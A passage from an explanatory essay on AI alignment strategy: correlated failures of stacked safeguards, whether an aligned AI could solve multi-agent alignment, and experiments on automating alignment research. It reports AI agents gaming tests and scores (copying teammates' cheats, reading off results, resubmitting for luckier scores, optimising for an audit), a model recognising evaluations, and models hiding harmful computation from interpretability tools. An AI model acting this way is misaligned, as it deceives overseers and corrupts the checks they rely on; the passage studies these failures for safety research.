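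They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail together only once in ten billion times. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. Even if only a tenth of each technique's failures come from one shared cause that disables all ten, that cause alone brings the combined failure rate to 1%, so the ten together are no better than the single technique.

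Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure through argument rather than experiments. They took seven alignment techniques, including training on human feedback, debate between AIs and interpretability-based changes to a model's activations, and asked which of seven general failure modes might apply to each. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One failure mode is a sudden jump in AI capability, which could take a model past the point where a technique works. Another is that developers may be unwilling or unable to accept the drawbacks of making AI safe, often lower performance. For example, building only AI as weak as that of 2010 would be safe, but many developers would refuse.

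Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, with notable variation between them. This is a reason for caution about stacking techniques, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail together, since two techniques can be vulnerable to the same condition and still fail on different occasions. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which include much of the newer interpretability work. They think these methods are promising additions because they differ from the ones they analyzed.

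The Sonnet 4.5 audit is a small piece of evidence that they are right. The model recognised the tests, which defeated the behavioural evaluation, but researchers could still find that recognition in its activations and weaken it. Interpretability can also expose a fault in another safeguard. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined methods for making a model "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

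A safeguard can be worth adding even if it is worse than those already in place. Suppose a monitor misses 50 of 1,000 harmful actions. A second monitor that misses 30% of harmful actions, independently of the first, would leave about 15 of those 50 uncaught. One that misses only 10%, but misses 40 of the same 50, would leave 40 uncaught. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Whether they are worth running alongside such classifiers depends on how many of the classifiers' misses they catch, which can't be worked out from an overall accuracy score. This is why Dung and Mai would often put research effort into a less reliable technique if its failures overlap less with those of other techniques.

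Developers can also create the overlap themselves. If they train a model until an interpretability tool raises no more alarms, its harmful computation may remain in a form the tool cannot detect. A model that has already learned to pass behavioural tests would then pass both checks. One commenter on Gao's post thought this sets the limit on how useful pragmatic interpretability can be, and suggested that developers could slow this process by using the tool to choose between approaches but never training against it directly. The commenter hoped that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of a problem.

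## Whether an aligned AI can be left to solve the rest

If researchers could align one capable AI, it might be able to solve the rest of the problem for them. One version of this idea, Shimi's second example, is that aligning one AI with one person is enough to make a world of many people and many AIs go well. Another version is that AI can do the remaining alignment research. Shimi's post does not discuss the research version, so applying his check to it extends his argument.

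### From one person and one AI to many

The vocabulary goes back to Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which describes people as delegating tasks to AI systems. The number of people comes first and the number of AI systems second, so in single/multi delegation one person delegates to several systems. An institution can count as a single person if it is organised well enough for an AI to treat it as one. Replacing "delegation" with "alignment" gives single-single alignment and multi-multi alignment. Multi-multi alignment means ensuring that many AIs serving many people produce acceptable results together.

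Critch and Krueger doubted that a world with one powerful AI and one user would last. Outsiders would want a share of the control, and rival groups would try to build their own AI. The creators might disagree about how to use the system, and they would have reasons to sell copies. An optimist could expect people to cope without special technical preparation, as governments did when they signed the Montreal Protocol 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. A pessimist could point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing traders' use of algorithms. Critch and Krueger did not try to settle which view was right, but they thought it wise to work on the technical problems early.

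The reduction implies that this early work is unnecessary. If somebody who really cared about multi-multi alignment had a fully aligned AI that was more capable than any human researcher, the AI could work on the problem better than people could. Shimi accepts this reasoning but objects that it needs a very ambitious kind of single-single alignment, in which "the AI learns my CEV and pursues it". CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) is what a person or humanity would want if better informed, wiser and more consistent. An AI that pursued its user's CEV would not have to wait for instructions. It might work to prevent an arms race because the user would want that on reflection, even if they had never thought about arms races.

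Shimi thinks researchers will probably build an AI that does what its user asks without killing anyone long before they build one that can be left to solve the rest. People may need multi-multi alignment, which involves many people and many AIs, while they have only the more modest kind of AI. Most of the people he has seen defend leaving the rest to an aligned AI work mainly on the modest kind.

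The ambitious version may not be a well-defined goal. The commenter who doubted that "human values" refers to anything coherent thought Shimi's mention of CEV might already cover this worry, but regarded CEV as a proposed solution and whether it works as an empirical question. Someone might, for example, reach different considered views depending on which facts they learned first, and then there would be no single extrapolated answer. This doubt matters less for the modest version, since an AI can follow many instructions without a complete account of what its user values.

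Combining people's values is also difficult, even if each person's values are coherent. Suppose three people rank three policies. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. An AI that knew all three people's CEVs perfectly would still need a rule for choosing between the policies, and the three might disagree about the rule.

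### What an obedient AI could pass on

A defender of the reduction could reply that the modest version is still useful here, because people can ask an obedient AI to help them coordinate. Forethought, a research organisation, expects near-term AI to make it much easier for groups to find deals that benefit everyone and to hold each other to account.

Suppose, for example, that two companies are deciding whether to cut back on safety testing to release a model sooner. If both test fully, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cut back, each gets 1. If only one cuts back, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by cutting back, whatever the other does, so an AI that faithfully advised either company on its own interests would recommend cutting back. If both companies followed this advice, each would get 1 instead of 3, even though both AIs were aligned with their users.

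Now suppose that the companies agree to test fully, and that a company that breaks the agreement has a probability *q* of being caught and penalized *L*. If the other company keeps its word, breaking the agreement is worth 4 − *qL* on average and keeping it is worth 3, so the agreement holds when *qL* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would be enough to make the agreement hold. Obedient AIs that could inspect each company's records might raise it that much without needing to know anybody's CEV.

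Shimi's objection defeats the claim that single-single alignment is enough, but partial success could still help a great deal, depending on what people ask their AIs to do. A company could also tell its AI to hide the missing tests, and an obedient AI might comply, which would lower *q*. One reader of Forethought's proposal thought the largest gains would come from an intermediary that all parties trusted to be neutral. An AI that obeys one of the parties does not qualify, so somebody would have to design the intermediary for that role.

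Critch later took a stronger position in an online discussion, arguing that giving everyone an AI faithful to its user could hasten a destructive outcome. Critch wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start by being transparent and visibly fair. Critch conceded that an extremely well-aligned AI might redesign itself this way for its users' sake, but said developers should not rely on that. This fits Shimi's distinction, since the ambitious version might repair the shortfall itself, while the modest version would probably need other people to do it.

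### Whether good conduct carries over to a group

Before asking whether aligned AIs can settle their users' conflicts, we can ask whether an AI that behaves well alone also behaves well among other AIs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were told not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

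Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Teammates were only part of the cause, since 30 of 68 single agents also cheated without seeing anyone else do it when Vaid told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%. Catching the cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better if they came before the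 system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, and 82% when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

A developer who had tested gpt-5.6-luna alone would have seen it follow the rule 93% of the time and could easily have expected similar conduct in a team. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Shimi's check would lead one to expect this, since the model that nearly always behaved well alone behaved worse in a group, while the one that always behaved well did not. This is thin evidence for a general rule, because Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions another team's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

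Cheating also depended on the task. In networks of 256 agents, where one planted agent cheated in every round, cheating on one problem reached 30% when honest agents gave no warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. All the experiments used programming problems, and none gave the agents users with conflicting aims, so they tested something easier than multi-multi alignment. Most of the models still had trouble with it. Researchers at Anthropic similarly found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

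### The case for automating alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for having AI do alignment research. He proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. This is AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could align a superintelligence without AI help could also build an alignment MVP and then have its help. It's also possible that people could build an alignment MVP but could never align a superintelligence without it.

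The other reason is speed. If AI greatly speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a few human researchers, the researchers will probably run out of time.

Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at success if people meet three conditions. They must be able to evaluate the research. They must either prevent AIs from scheming to undermine it or get good research from AIs that are scheming. And they must provide enough time, computing power, data and staff. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly fail at any of these. Humans could use an alignment MVP without handing over control, since they could keep supervising the research and step in when they found a problem.

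Carlsmith's plan is less vulnerable to Shimi's check than the claim alone that AI will do the rest, because it relies on partial success from the beginning. Carlsmith would first automate empirical alignment research, which people can check by experiment, and use it to improve the methods for checking everything else. That includes conceptual alignment research, which reviewers mostly have to check by thinking through the arguments. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in fields like this, such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, than in empirical ones.

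The plan could fall short in Garrabrant's sense if the AI is not good enough at research. It could fall short in Shimi's sense if the research fixes some failures and misses others, which could happen even with a very capable AI.

### Nine copies of Claude and a measurable problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reported an experiment in automating a small part of alignment research. Researchers had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

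The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The student's best possible score is the one it would reach if it trained on correct answers. Suppose that score is 80% and the teacher scores 60%. If the student scores 75% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher's score and its own best, so the PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher.

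Two human researchers spent seven days refining four promising methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude, which shared their findings and code in a forum, reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

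The methods carried over less well to other settings. The agents had developed them on chat tasks, using two small open models. On new tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but 47% in coding, which was still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. That trial tested only one idea with a simple scoring method, so it doesn't show that the approach cannot work on larger models.

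Some agents also gamed the scoring. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but ran the code and read off the result. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. They could do so because they understood exactly what the agents were supposed to do and had deliberately chosen a problem with one objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack.

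### Ten failures with public tests

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, moved closer to the work of aligning real models. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. Their score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that they had closed, and their overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero.

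According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept their benefit on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, because methods the agents developed against only one did not generalise.

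The agents' best methods also outscored ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning AI method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Even so, instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a model could lose about ten points without failing the check. The methods that improved safety may therefore have made the models less useful than passing the check suggests.

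In the test most relevant to leaving alignment to AI, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some alignment-relevant training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had optimised for the automated audit that produced this score, and the audit covered only the ten chosen failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the study, notes that the result does not directly apply to alignment overall.

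A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. None of the flagged attempts is among the methods that Chen and colleagues reported, but they note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Research that people cannot check

Both experiments gave the agents a score that people had good reason to trust. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), considers what happens without such a score. It sets scheming aside and asks whether AIs doing honest research could still lead people to release a dangerous system.

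They are concerned about tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one. If people train AIs to do research by approving good work, the AIs learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Developers cannot count on correcting such errors by trial and error, as Shimi also warned.

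Developers also have to combine many results into an overall judgement of whether the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI is not scheming but all rely on the same assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the initial chance of scheming is 50% and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is still a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless, the chance of scheming is about 10%. Developers who treated the papers as independent would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of 100, even if every paper was sound given its assumption. Ten more papers with the same assumption would make the system look even safer but would hardly change the actual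 risk.

Partial success in alignment research accumulates only if people can check the results. A training method that reduces deception on tests its inventor never saw is worth having even if nobody solves the rest of alignment, and other researchers can build on it. Where people can't check, an AI that does most of the research well may make them more confident without giving them better reason to be.

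Carlsmith hopes that a large amount of checkable research will produce ways to check the rest. One possible way is to split a hard question into easier ones that people can judge. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this could help, but note that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgement, and that existing methods don't handle answers whose errors are related. They suggest trying such methods on questions that experts can answer reliably and non-experts cannot. If non-experts with AI assistance usually reached the experts' answers, developers would have some evidence that people can supervise research beyond their own expertise. Developers would still have to judge how far that evidence extends to questions that no human expert can answer.
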